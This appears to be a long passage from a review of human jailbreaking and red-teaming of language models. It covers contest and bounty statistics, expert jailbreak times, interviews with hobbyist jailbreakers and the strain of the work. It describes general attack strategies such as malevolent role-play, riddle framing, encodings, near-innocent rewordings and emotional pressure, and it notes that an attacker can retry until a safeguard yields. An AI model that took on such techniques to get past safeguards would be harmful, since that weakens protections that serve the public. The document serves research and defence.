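In the statistical model, u_i is the worker's own tendency to score higher or lower than average. The other effects included the target model's size and safety method, how harmful the worker's goal appeared, and the recruitment platform. Some workers were considerably more effective than others even after these adjustments. However, the main comparison between target models hardly changed after allowing for differences between workers.

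The estimates of skill depend on a shaky measure of success. The researchers measured effectiveness with an automated harmlessness score from a model trained on workers' choices of which of two replies was more harmful. Prolific workers made most of those choices, so they probably had the most influence on the model. Human judges also disagreed a good deal. On a five-point scale, the original worker and three reviewers reached a Fleiss's kappa of 0.32, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Workers also chose their own topics, so some may have scored well by choosing easier harms. Requests for advice on violence, for example, seemed to succeed more often than attempts to draw out offensive language.

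### Is talent split into two groups?

After a ten-day contest in September 2025, its organisers claimed that attackers fall into two distinct groups. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties, and Hack The Box, which runs security training, set 11 challenges in which players had to make AI systems reveal protected data or give manipulated outputs. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that 504 people registered and 217 were active. Among active players, completion fell from 98% on the introductory challenge to 34% on the last. The paper describes the distribution of skill as "bimodal", meaning that it has two peaks, with about a third of players solving everything and many solving very little. *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF*, by Bozdemir and Bertollo, repeats the claim for a wider audience and recommends training to close the gap.

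The 98% figure is high largely because "active" meant having solved at least one challenge. Of everyone who registered, 42% solved the introductory challenge. The result for the last challenge also depends heavily on who is counted. The study uses "players" and "teams" interchangeably.

| Group | Number | Solved the last challenge |
|---|---|---|
| All registered | 504 | 15% |
| Active players | 217 | 34% |
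| Players who opened the last challenge | 170 | 44% |
| Players who had solved all ten others | 123 | 59% |

Of the active players, 47 never opened the last challenge. They may have run out of time, lost interest or expected to fail, so their missing result doesn't directly measure their ability.

A rough calculation from the study's totals also suggests that players never opened nearly half of the earlier challenges they left unsolved. If all 217 players had solved the first ten challenges, there would have been 2,170 solves, but there were 1,698, a shortfall of 472. Players opened challenges 2,116 times in total and solved them 1,772 times, which leaves at most 344 openings without a solve. At least 96 of those were on the last challenge, so at most 248 of the 472 missing solves were challenges that a player opened and failed. Players never opened the remaining challenges, which number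 at least 224. This assumes that every solve needed its own opening, which seems likely from the way the platform recorded them.

Late starts also explain most of the long times to a first solve, as Bozdemir and colleagues acknowledge. The median time was 13.6 hours from the beginning of the contest but 19 minutes from when each player first opened a challenge. The number of players who took more than a day was 68 by the first measure and 11 by the second. A late start is a weaker explanation for solving few challenges, because someone who began a day late still had nine days left.

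The distribution of solves does not clearly have two humps either. More than half of the active players solved at least ten of the 11 challenges, and the other 93 averaged about five. A test with mostly easy questions will produce many high scores even if ability has only one hump, because it doesn't separate the people near the top. In a caption, Bozdemir and colleagues more accurately call the distribution "left-skewed", meaning that scores cluster at the high end with a tail of lower ones.

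There is still good evidence that players differ in ability or persistence. Of the 123 players who had solved all ten other challenges, 72 solved the last one, compared with only two of the 47 others who opened it. Among people who tried, earlier success strongly predicted later success. This fits a continuous range of ability as well as it fits two groups.

### How much depends on who takes part

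The sample size for estimating a campaign's success rate is closer to its effective number of attackers (N_eff) than to its number of attempts. In the injection contest, if the top 50 attackers sent 88% of the chats, N_eff for chats can't exceed about 64, and it will be lower if those 50 sent unequal numbers of chats. The corresponding limit for the 2022 crowdworkers is about 77 out of 324.

This can make a result much less certain than it looks. If all 271,588 chats were independent, the 95% margin of error on the 3.2% hit rate would be about 0.07 percentage points. If individual hit rates have a standard deviation of two points (a guess for illustration), then with 64 effective contributors the margin from the choice of people alone is 1.96 × 2 / √64, or about 0.5 points, seven times as large. Comparisons between models are less affected when the same people attack all of them, but comparisons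 between tactics may be more affected, since one person can send thousands of attempts using one favourite tactic. The organisers warn of this for their own ranking of tactics, where success rates ranged only from 1.6% to 4.3%.

It is hard to pick out talented attackers from a leaderboard. Someone with an average success rate who sends 20 chats has about an even chance of getting no breaks, so many people at the bottom may be no worse than average. Reliably distinguishing an attacker who succeeds in 3% of chats from one who succeeds in 6% takes about 750 independent chats from each, against targets of the same difficulty. Organisers looking for skill could give candidates the same tasks and a fixed number of tries, or reward breaks that others fail to achieve. In LLMail-Inject, a contest with 621 participants in 224 teams, teams earned bonus points for solving levels that few others solved,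 according to Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge LLMail-Inject* (2025).

CAISI, the AI centre within NIST, helped plan the analysis of the injection contest. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends such contests for learning what dedicated adversaries can find. That is a reasonable use for them, since 50 people account for most of the successful attacks. People who send a few chats and leave hardly affect the total, which is another reason a contest reveals little about ordinary users.

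The overall success rate may barely change if one strong attacker stays away. In the injection contest, an average member of the top 50 supplied less than 2% of all breaks. The range of methods depends more on individuals. Without four particular contestants, the organisers would have missed the four widest-reaching templates, at least in that form. In 2022, Anthropic's own researchers found in informal tests that they could break a safety-trained model by asking it to play a malevolent character. Ganguli and colleagues report that none of the crowdworkers' 38,961 attempts used this type of attack.

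## How many attempts and hours a jailbreak takes

Most attempts to get past a language model's defences fail, but people who keep trying often succeed. The largest set of figures on this comes from Crucible, the public puzzle site whose most active user made 37,698 attempts. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* analyses 400 days of the site's logs, from February 2024 to March 2025. In that time, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges, and 1.97% of the attempts succeeded. But when all of a user's attempts at the same challenge are counted as one case, users eventually succeeded in 48.8% of cases.

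### Attempts on Crucible

Crucible belongs to Dreadnode, an AI security company. In many of its challenges, the user has to extract a secret string, called a flag, from a model told to protect it. In others, the user must make a model produce an exact phrase, get a database assistant to show a hidden table, or get an agent to run a forbidden command. Each message counts as one attempt, whether the user types it into a chat page or sends it with a script. The server confirms each solution with a signed token, so judging errors should matter much less here than in studies where a language model judges the answers.

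Most of these tasks are closer to prompt injection than to jailbreaking in the strict sense, because a flag is harmless. The target models were also weak, even for their time. Many challenges ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo or Mixtral 8x7B, so the 1.97% is weak evidence about current models. The relation between attempts and eventual success is more likely to hold for them.

A first check on that relation is to assume that every attempt had the same independent 1.97% chance of success. A user would then need about 35 attempts for even odds of solving a challenge. The paper's list of challenges adds up to 6,627 user-challenge pairs, so the average pair received about 32 attempts. With 32 attempts per pair, users would be expected to solve 47% of challenges, and they solved 48.8%.

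The close match is only weak support for the formula. Users made 4,214 successful attempts. If they had all stopped at their first success on each challenge, they would have solved exactly 4,214 pairs, whatever the odds of a single attempt. They solved 3,233, so the other 981 successes were repeats on challenges they had already solved. The formula, assuming equal attempts for every pair, implies about 1,070 repeats. The match shows only that this number was about right, which could easily have happened by luck.

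### Where the simple formula fails

The formula does badly on individual challenges, because their difficulty varies enormously.

| Challenge | Success per attempt | Attempts for even odds | Users who solved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest ("pieceofcake") | 28.14% | 2 to 3 | 87 of 92 |
| Hardest ("brig1") | 0.03% | about 2,300 | 14 of 311 |

In the hardest challenge, users had to make an agent run system commands that would reveal protected information. They made 55,201 attempts, over a quarter of the site's total and about 177 per person. If each attempt had succeeded at the site's overall rate of 1.97%, a person making 177 attempts would have had a 97% chance of at least one success, but fewer than 5% of the people who tried this challenge solved it. The overall rate depends partly on how many attempts people made at the hardest challenges.

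The most active user made almost 18% of all attempts. If all of those failed, the success rate for everyone else would be 2.4%, compared with 1.97% for the whole site, so one person could noticeably lower the average.

The median user made only 18 attempts across all challenges, which gives a 30% chance of solving at least one at the average success rate. At most 30% of the less active half should therefore have solved a challenge, yet 59% of all users did. For the average rate to explain this, 88% of the more active half would have had to solve one, even if everyone in the less active half made 18 attempts. More likely, many people who made few attempts spent them on easy challenges, where a few are enough.

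The remaining problem is that people learn from earlier attempts. One user adjusted a request in response to refusals and obtained a flag on the twelfth attempt by presenting it as the answer to a riddle. That attempt probably had a much better chance of success than the first. Across a group, however, the success rate can fall with each further attempt even if everyone is improving, because the most able people solve the challenge early and leave. The overall figures can't be used to separate these effects.

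Some of the longest runs of attempts were fully automated. About 5% of the user-challenge pairs included some automation, and these were solved more often than the purely manual ones (69.5% against 47.6%). A total that combines scripted messages with a person's considered attempts doesn't describe either very well.

### Time spent by those who gave up

Users who solved a challenge spent a median of 22 minutes on it, while those who failed spent 42 minutes. People stop when they find a solution, which happens sooner on easy challenges. People who get stuck, more often on hard challenges, keep going until they lose patience. The difference in times therefore doesn't mean that working longer makes people less likely to succeed.

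The 42 minutes is also how long people tried before giving up, which can be far less time than they would have needed (statisticians call such data censored). A more useful measure would be the chance of success in the next ten minutes among people still trying after, say, half an hour. Calculated separately for each challenge, it would show whether people who keep trying continue to succeed. It wouldn't show whether those who quit would have done as well as those who stayed.

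The 22-minute figure needs some caution because the paper elsewhere gives median solving times of 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with automation. A median for everyone can't be higher than the medians of both groups, so these figures must measure different things. The solving times also run from a user's first message to the successful one, including breaks, so someone who leaves a puzzle overnight can have a long solving time after very little work.

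Many users may also have had limited time. Organisers used Crucible for events at the Black Hat security conference and for Singapore's government technology agency, and 598 users connected from Singapore.

### Thousands of hours against Anthropic's classifiers

An attacker on Crucible needed one success, usually against an old model, but Anthropic's bounty for its early classifiers required a universal jailbreak that drew out answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. From 800 applications, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people based on their available time, red-teaming experience and ethical judgement. Of these, 183 counted as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked at least three.

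Sharma and colleagues estimated the hours from usage logs by dividing time into blocks of fixed length and counting every block in which a person used the system. They then adjusted the totals using participants' own reports of their hours, and paid $50 for each survey answer regardless of the number given. The adjusted total was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, or about 26 hours per active participant. They warn that people may have overstated their hours, which would make the estimate too high.

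Participants submitted 113 reports, and none answered all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives. Nine reports met that standard on more than six questions. When the researchers required roughly the same detail as an unguarded model, no report answered more than five questions, and the best participant answered only six across several reports. Anthropic paid $95,000, including almost $3,000 for surveys.

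Even the partial successes probably overstate what participants got, because the best reports mainly exploited the scoring. Some reworded a dangerous question until it was almost innocent, and others produced very long answers that collected points through their length. Success also varied by question, from four successful reports on the hardest to over 30 on the easiest.

A result of zero still gives some information about the time needed. Suppose that people find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate, with an average of H hours per find. The chance of finding none in T hours is then

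P(none in T hours) = e^(−T/H)

With T at 4,720 hours, this chance is about 5% if H is 1,600 hours. At the low end of the estimate for T, an H of about 1,080 hours gives the same chance. If all hours were equally productive, the test would therefore be evidence that a universal jailbreak takes more than a thousand hours on average.

The bounty's 183 participants worked for about 26 hours each, and many of them must have spent their first hours learning how the system reacted and trying the same well-known tricks. One expert team working for 4,720 hours would go through this only once and could build on its earlier failures, so the two efforts probably aren't equivalent. The bounty gives better evidence about what a varied group can do in a few days each than about what one determined team can do in two years.

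The tested system was also too strict for real use because it refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service. The improved classifiers refused far less, but the bounty's participants never attacked them directly. The 4,720 hours therefore don't apply to a version that customers could use.

Sharma and colleagues also put rough numbers on their argument that a dangerous project needs many correct answers in a row. Their best participant got detailed answers to six of the ten questions, so they assume a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting detailed answers at ten steps in a row would then be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. They acknowledge that this treats the steps as independent and equally hard. An attacker who could fill one gap from a textbook would have better odds.

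### Expert time to a universal jailbreak

Government testers have instead measured effort by timing how long specialists take to find a universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 describes biological misuse tests of two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the first system, while experts needed over seven hours for the second and had to develop a new attack. The institute describes this as a roughly 40-fold increase in effort.

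The difference is large, but two results can't establish a trend, and search times also vary by luck. Under the constant-rate model above, a single seven-hour search is compatible with an average anywhere from about two hours to about 280. Search times for two equally secure systems would differ by a factor of at least 42, in either direction, about one time in 21. Better safeguards are therefore a more likely explanation than luck, especially since the first system was broken with a public method, but the true ratio could be far from 40.

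The increase also didn't apply to every system or every kind of request. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested and reports that basic, widely available methods still worked on some recent systems. Requests outside biology were often much easier to jailbreak, even on the same model. Experts jailbroke open-weight systems about as quickly as the less well-defended closed ones. An attacker who has the weights can cheaply train the refusals away and switch off any separate classifier.

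More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. UK AISI used human attacks from the 2025 agent contest and found that scores on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness between models. It attributes the differences mainly to how much developers invest in defences. This would explain why the time experts need to jailbreak a model can rise sharply for one company's biological safeguards and barely change elsewhere.

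In 2026 tests involving cyberattacks, experts still needed only hours to develop a jailbreak. According to The Decoder, UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including tasks where the model acts as an agent over several steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but UK AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

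OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for its next release, reports that the cyber safeguards on the most capable version, GPT-5.6 Sol, block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. UK AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, "often developed within hours". The jailbroken model also appeared to keep its skill on public tests of offensive hacking, whereas some jailbreaks get an answer but make the model too confused to be useful.

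| Target | Topic | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's prototype classifiers | chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | about 4,720 hours by 183 active people | no universal jailbreak |
| Unnamed system | biological misuse | 10 minutes of expert time | universal, from a public method |
| Unnamed system released six months later | biological misuse | over 7 hours of expert time | universal, from a new method |
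| GPT-5.5 | cyberattacks | 6 hours | universal |
| GPT-5.6 | cyberattacks | often within hours | universal in every round |

The rows can't be used to rank the systems by security, because the tests differed in topic, pass mark, access and tester skill. The system in the first test also refused nearly half of ordinary traffic. The time given for GPT-5.6, "hours", is too vague to show whether it was harder to break than GPT-5.5.

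Repeated rounds of testing give some evidence of whether a system has many weaknesses, which the time taken to find one jailbreak does not. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak that UK AISI reported, yet the testers found others in the next round. If there had been only a few weaknesses, fixing them should have made the next one much harder to find. UK AISI expects further testing to turn up similar jailbreaks.

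Some developers report robustness in attempts instead of hours. One evaluation in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives n attempts to automated attackers that adapt over several messages. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt. This is stricter than an average success rate and closer to a real attack, which needs to work only once. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than earlier models, but the evaluation leaves out the classifiers that protect the public product.

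In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding by the second attempt against Sol and by the eighth against Astra. The six extra attempts would take a person a few minutes. But the 8.5% of requests that Astra did not refuse may be concentrated in a few kinds of request, in which case repeated attempts at the others would fail.

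The comparison between models may also favour the newer one. For another set of tests in the Astra system card, OpenAI used attacks that attacker models had written specifically to beat its earlier models, so those models were bound to do worse. Half of these attacks came from an attacker model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, which makes the result more convincing. But a person starting from scratch against Astra would look for Astra's own weaknesses.

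### What the hours leave out

The times reported for expert jailbreaks leave out earlier work that the experts relied on. The ten-minute jailbreak was so quick because someone else had already found and published the method. Experts working on a new attack also draw on years of practice. OpenAI says that many of its outside red-teamers have worked on several launches, so they already know its rules, its models and how to refine attacks efficiently. UK AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts did, but the seven-hour figure doesn't show how much longer.

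Special access probably shortens the search further. For GPT-5.6, UK AISI could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and the reasoning of the model that decides whether to block an answer, and could immediately see how the classifiers had labelled each message. An ordinary attacker often can't tell whether the model refused a request or a classifier blocked it, which makes it harder to know which part of the attack to change.

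Anthropic gave its bounty participants less information, though still more than an outsider would have. It described the system's design and let participants resubmit a report once, after telling them which answers had passed. The extra information makes the participants' failure somewhat stronger evidence that the system is hard to break, and it makes UK AISI's speed somewhat less impressive. It is hard to say how much the information mattered, because no test compared the same experts attacking the same system with and without it.

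Developers still have reasons to give testers such access. They want to find weaknesses before release. Four private organisations had little more than a month to test GPT-5.6, while an attacker may have much longer. If inside information lets a tester find a weakness in six hours that an outsider would find in six months, the developer gains time to fix it, but six hours is a poor estimate of the outsider's effort.

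Counts of attempts and hours also leave out the risk of losing an account. OpenAI monitors accounts for repeated attempts at prohibited work and may restrict or ban the accounts involved. Invited testers have little reason to worry about this, but an attacker who keeps triggering the classifiers for seven hours may have to keep opening new accounts.

This effort also affects OpenAI's argument for concentrating on universal jailbreaks. Serious cyberattacks take dozens to hundreds of exchanges with a model, and OpenAI argues that the attacker's effort rises exponentially if each exchange needs its own jailbreak. That depends on whether the attacker must start again after a failure. If a job takes 100 exchanges and each message gets through 90% of the time, an attacker who must start again after any failure would complete about one run in 38,000. An attacker who can retry the failed message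 would need about 111 messages on average, only 11 more than if every message got through.

Bans and lost progress push an attacker towards the first case, and unlimited free retries push them towards the second. If an operator got better at noticing failed attempts and acting on them, its system could therefore become much harder to abuse, even if an expert still needed the same amount of time to find a jailbreak.

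## What interviews show about hobbyist jailbreakers

Much of the time people spend on jailbreaking is unpaid, and logs of their attempts don't record why they do it. *Summon a demon and bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2025) reports interviews with 28 people who tried to make language models misbehave. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

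The researchers first approached the most active people in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked each to suggest others. The group included an artist, a game designer, a penetration tester (someone paid to break into computer systems) and an inventory worker at a cannabis farm. Half reported a postgraduate degree, and their employers included Microsoft and Google. Some belonged to professional red teams, but most were hobbyists in the sense that they attacked models in their own time, not that they lacked technical training. Twelve of the people approached were not men, and only four of those agreed to take part.

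Inie and colleagues used grounded theory, in which researchers build a theory from interviews instead of testing an existing hypothesis. They start analysing after the first interview and use what they find to adjust the later ones. After its first interview, the team decided to ask people to share their screens and attack a model live, since people often can't fully describe what they do by habit. The recordings total 1,603 minutes, about 57 per person. The researchers attached 265 labels to more than 2,000 passages, grouped most of the labels into 16 categories, and judged that further interviews would add little. One interviewee became the third author and helped with the labelling. He knew the subject well, but his involvement made the analysis less independent of the people it describes.

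This method can show what people do, but not how common or effective it is. The researchers mostly avoid giving numbers, reasoning that a practice used by only one person is still a way of jailbreaking. Apart from the live demonstrations, their evidence of success comes from participants' own accounts.

### Five features, two of them built in

The participants had no common name for what they did. Six called it prompt engineering and four called it red-teaming, while others preferred alchemy, scrying or fairness evaluation. Inie and colleagues chose "LLM red teaming" and identified five features of the activity: it seeks limits, has no malicious intent, is manual, depends on a community and requires an "alchemist mindset".

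One participant explained the search for limits by saying that prompt engineering gets a model to do what you want, while red-teaming gets it to do something you want and its creators don't. Participants most often compared the model to a fortress, with walls to get around and back doors to find. In practice, red-teaming overlapped with normal use. The same people also asked models for recipes or help with learning, which taught them how models react.

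The interviewees' lack of malice and their manual methods partly reflect how the researchers chose them. The researchers looked for people who published their attacks, and they treat open sharing as part of what defines red-teaming. Someone planning a fraud has little reason to publish a working method or discuss it in a recorded interview. The researchers also chose people who write prompts by hand. The interviews therefore can't show that most jailbreakers mean well or that most work without automation.

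The "alchemist mindset" means mixing ingredients without knowing why a mixture works. One participant compared it to "hacking at something with a machete". Another liked to call prompts spells and models demons, because the joke reminded him not to trust his own theories about the models too much. Readers of such interviews have reason for similar caution, because an experienced jailbreaker can show which prompt worked, but their explanation of why it worked may be a guess. To know, they would have to change one part of the prompt at a time, and few participants were that systematic.

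### Curiosity, fun and worry

Most participants attacked models for fun or out of curiosity. One described a "trance state of trial and error" that could take up an hour or two he hadn't planned to spend. Another asked for a fight between characters from Tolkien and Marvel, got a scene in which they discussed their feelings and hugged, and found it more entertaining than a fight. People who enjoy their failures will probably make more attempts, and the contest data suggest that the number of attempts explains much of who succeeds. Enjoyment may therefore help people succeed, although the interviews didn't test this.

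Many participants were also worried about the technology. One wanted to stop OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, from believing that he had his models under control. Others wanted to get or keep a job in the field. Attention was another motive, and one participant recalled that about 100,000 people had seen a tweet of an amusing ChatGPT answer.

These motives affect which failures people look for. Participants described informal games where the player has to get a model to explain how to make methamphetamine, raise the dead or turn the world into paper clips. Such answers make good screenshots, but a collection of them is a poor guide to the most serious risks. Several participants doubted that offensive language, which got much of the press attention, was the worst problem. They more often mentioned misinformation, automated hacking and attacks on software built around a model.

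They also thought that harm depends on who is affected. If someone goads a chatbot for twenty messages until it gives a rude reply that nobody else sees, hardly anyone is worse off, but a reply that reveals private information is a serious failure however long it took to get. If a campaign counts each of these as one break, its total won't show the difference.

Good intentions didn't always prevent harmful results. One participant explained a prompt injection to someone who had shown him a website for children's stories. When that person tried it, the site began producing pictures of people being beheaded.

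### Twelve strategies in five groups

From the interviews, Inie and colleagues drew up 12 strategies, or general approaches, and 35 techniques for carrying them out.

| Group | Strategies | Techniques | General idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 15 | change the form of the text, for example with code, an encoding or a very formal style |
| Rhetoric | 2 | 5 | persuade, distract or question the model as one might a person |
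| Possible worlds | 2 | 3 | describe a setting where the usual rules do not apply |
| Fictionalizing | 3 | 7 | use a familiar genre, story or role |
| Stratagems | 2 | 5 | exploit how models work, for example by generating many answers or asking the model itself for ideas |

The total of 35 counts one technique twice because it serves two strategies. The number of techniques in each group doesn't measure how often people used them or how well they worked. Language has the most techniques partly because the list counts each encoding separately, while a whole invented world may count only once. Most of the groups need no programming, which fits the mix of people interviewed.

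Inie and colleagues point out that later lists, compiled from published prompts or contest entries, contain mostly the same categories. This gives their own list some support, but the evidence is not fully independent, because the interviewees were among the most visible jailbreakers at the time and people who wrote prompts later may have learned from their posts.

Participants seldom planned an attack in detail before starting. They relied on intuition from earlier attempts, changed their approach as replies came in, and stopped when an answer seemed good enough. Most non-professionals estimated that they spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on one attack, and occasionally a day if they meant to write about it. Experts have since needed far more time against some well-defended systems.

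Some participants recognized that "good enough" is a loose standard. One criticized people who regenerate an answer 100 times, get 12 toxic ones and claim that the model is 12% toxic. Others tested attacks on a model whose system prompt they had written, so they could tell whether it had really revealed what it was supposed to withhold.

### How methods spread and stop working

One participant estimated that the most active circle in early 2023 had at most a dozen people on Twitter, who kept adopting and changing each other's ideas in group chats. People also exchanged attacks on Reddit, Discord, Slack and TikTok, and professional red-teamers from different companies had a private Slack group.

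Knowledge also moved from hobbyists to companies. A professional red-teamer told Inie and colleagues that their team had an academic framework for attacking models that output numbers. When the output became text, the team started over by doing what Twitter users had been doing for six months. The best-known role-play prompts had templates that anyone could copy, so a beginner could start with an attack others had refined.

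Participants readily credited others. One, who had collected many early jailbreaks in a blog post, insisted that most were other people's work. Such collections were valuable because almost nobody kept good records. Attacks circulated as screenshots, and most participants had only scattered notes, though many thought they should have something better. As a result, we often can't tell who invented a method, or whether the most famous jailbreakers are the best inventors or the ones who publish most.

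Jailbreakers seem to have kept sharing tips even when competing for money. *Gray Swan AI*, a contestant's account of the company's September 2024 jailbreaking contest, describes rivals swapping tips and helping each other on Discord while racing to win. This is one person's warm recollection, and a contestant can share small tips while keeping the best attack private. A large bounty for a single universal jailbreak gives people a stronger reason not to share.

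When someone publishes an attack, the developer also learns what to fix. Participants saw methods stop working from week to week, and had to reword the attack or look for another. Inie and colleagues observe that specific techniques usually stop working sooner than the strategies behind them. One participant noticed that the standard form of prompt injection failed against Anthropic's model, and wondered whether the attack had lasted only from early to late 2022. But thousands of injections succeeded in later contests, so the attack still worked in other forms.

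The same participant expected that attacks exploiting real ambiguity about what a model should answer would keep working longer than blunt commands to ignore its instructions. That prediction seems right so far. Almost innocent rewordings were among the better attacks in Anthropic's classifier bounty, and they are hard to block without also refusing legitimate users.

### A larger community and stronger models

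The scene has grown a lot since those interviews. The Greek magazine LiFO summarizes the Guardian's 2026 reporting on David McCarthy, who runs a Discord server with almost 9,000 jailbreakers. According to LiFO, people in such communities want to improve safety, satisfy their curiosity or get around filters that annoy them, and some have much darker aims. McCarthy says he likes to learn rules in order to bend them, and he accepts that someone could use the shared techniques for something dangerous. His server usefully corrects the picture from the 2023 sample, because people with bad intentions can also read techniques that are shared openly.

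Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* (2026) puts the number of red-teamers on Gray Swan's Arena at about 15,000, while Gray Swan claims more than 23,000 in *Research-First AI Security*. The two figures may count different things or come from different dates, and neither shows how many people are active.

Forbes profiles one contestant, Kameron Bettridge, a 23-year-old security engineer at the games company Blizzard Entertainment. He was never a great believer in AI and began jailbreaking because he found it funny to watch models fail. In almost a year he took part in more than 1,000 challenges and earned $10,000, or at most about $10 per challenge, which is little for someone in his profession. As AI spread, he came to see the testing as important, because anyone can now use very powerful models and some people try to do harm with them. That concern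 may have helped to keep him jailbreaking, though one profile can't show whether his motives are typical.

Participants' accounts of their success in 2023 are the most outdated part of the interviews. One professional could not name a model that his team had failed to break. His claim was unverified, concerned early models, and covered any kind of misbehaviour. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports much harder tests, in which the research organisation FAR.AI tried to get models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for them at an estimated cost below $14,000.

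These results don't refute the claim, because a model can resist those attacks and still say something rude or silly. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, told the Guardian that jailbreaking is a matter of degree. According to LiFO's account of his view, clever wording may get a less serious answer within minutes, while getting dangerous material from the most advanced models can take specialists days. Anyone who claims to have "jailbroken" a new model should therefore say what the model did, how reliably it did so, and who checked the answer.

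### Red-teaming as a job

Hobbyists can choose their own targets and stop when they like, but employees often can't. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it. They included company red-teamers, engineers with red-teaming duties, university researchers, outsourced workers and a product manager. More than half had under a year of experience, and only two were women. The researchers recruited through social networks and personal referrals, so this sample also favors people who were easy to reach and willing to talk.

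Employers strongly influenced what these workers could find. At one large social media company, a team of four checked a system that writes comments under users' posts. Each member got a list of keywords to monitor, and the team discussed only what was on those lists. However skilled they were, all four could easily have missed a harm that no keyword covered.

In other organisations the same person attacked the system, wrote the report and recommended repairs. This gives an attacker a better chance of seeing a weakness fixed, but it leaves less time for finding new ones. Testing often began after the product was finished, just before release, when major changes would be hard.

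Managers did not always welcome successful attacks. One outsourced red-teamer's team generated fake reports of weather disasters with entertaining details. Managers first thought such content might promote the product on social media, but later angrily ordered the team to stop its attacks. He thought the managers wanted the defenders to win. Ren and colleagues list this kind of resistance, along with inertia and mediocrity, among the organisational problems that make red-teaming less effective.

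The workers also had only a vague idea of whom they were protecting. They variously named teenagers, gullible readers and an online shop's own customers, and few of them used research on actual users. One company tried to bring in a different perspective by training what it called "high-quality users" to work as attackers alongside its professional red-teamers. Automated tools hadn't replaced manual work. Eleven of 15 red-teamers had high hopes for such tools but didn't rely on the ones available.

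These interviews show that a company can hire capable attackers and still get little from them if it tells them where to look and resents what they find. Because the interviews differ from the 2023 ones in country, date and type of work, comparing the two sets can't isolate the effect of employment on jailbreakers.

### The emotional cost

Valen Tagliabue, one of the jailbreakers in the Guardian's reporting, studied psychology and cognitive science and specializes in attacks that use emotional pressure. LiFO describes how he spent hours manipulating a chatbot into ignoring its safety rules, sometimes playing cruel or abusive roles. Afterwards he felt euphoric in a hotel room, but the next day he found himself crying on his terrace. He also says he has seen other jailbreakers push themselves too far and have breakdowns.

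The 2023 interviews contain almost no sign of this. Inie and colleagues' labels for personal reactions include frustration, disbelief and surprise, but not distress. Many of the participants had been attacking chatbots for only a short time and were mostly playing. People whom the work had upset may also have stopped, or may have been less willing to talk about it. A journalist, by contrast, has good reason to choose a striking case. Neither source can therefore show how common the problem is, and *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes how little research exists on it.

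*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) explains why red-teaming might strain people differently from content moderation, in which workers review harmful posts made by others. A red-teamer has to imagine what a malicious person would want, play that person, draw out the harmful answer, document it and start again. Taking an active part may cause guilt or shame that only reading harmful content would not. Some red-teamers worry about what their talent for the work reveals about them, and people who test for abuse of their own group may be under extra strain.

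The paper has no data of its own, and the evidence it cites varies in strength. In the most relevant research, Zhang and colleagues studied people who work with harmful AI content and found disturbed sleep, intrusive thoughts and constant alertness to danger among red-teamers. They also found that the better people were at red-teaming, the worse they felt about themselves. If that holds more widely, campaigns could be losing some of their best attackers to strain, but nobody seems to have measured this.

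Pendse and colleagues also cite a virtual version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which people gave electric shocks to a learner they knew was not real. They still showed physical signs of stress, though weaker ones when the learner communicated only by text, much as a chatbot does with a jailbreaker. This supports the idea that knowing the other party is a machine doesn't remove all discomfort. The experiment can't show lasting harm, and the paper's comparisons with soldiers and slaughterhouse workers are even weaker evidence, because those people really killed.

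By contrast, the crowdworkers in Anthropic's 2022 campaign felt positive about their tasks, according to the same paper. But they had short conversations on topics they chose, which is different from playing an abuser for weeks.

Pendse and colleagues borrow ways of managing the strain from other professions. Actors deliberately step out of a role after a performance and talk with colleagues about how it felt. A red-teamer could do the same, and could use a separate computer profile or chat application for the work. By one account, social workers burn out less when their cases vary, which suggests rotating red-teamers between projects. War photographers treat disturbing material like radiation, whose harm depends on the dose, and learn their own warning signs, such as drinking more or doubting the point of the job.

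Organisations could also employ people who know red-teaming well enough to notice when someone is struggling. Non-disclosure agreements make it harder to get outside support, but Pendse and colleagues think these agreements may cover only the vulnerabilities, not the feelings of the person who found them. If so, people from different companies could talk to each other about the strain. The researchers also propose a professional body, modelled on actors' unions, to negotiate recovery time and help contract workers get health care.

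All of this rests on analogy, and the paper cites no trial of these measures with red-teamers. Most of the measures also assume an employer, which a hobbyist doesn't have. Tagliabue has made his own arrangements. He now lives in Thailand near a temple and a beach, and watches the sunrise and does yoga before he opens his computer.

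## How a skilled attacker builds an attack

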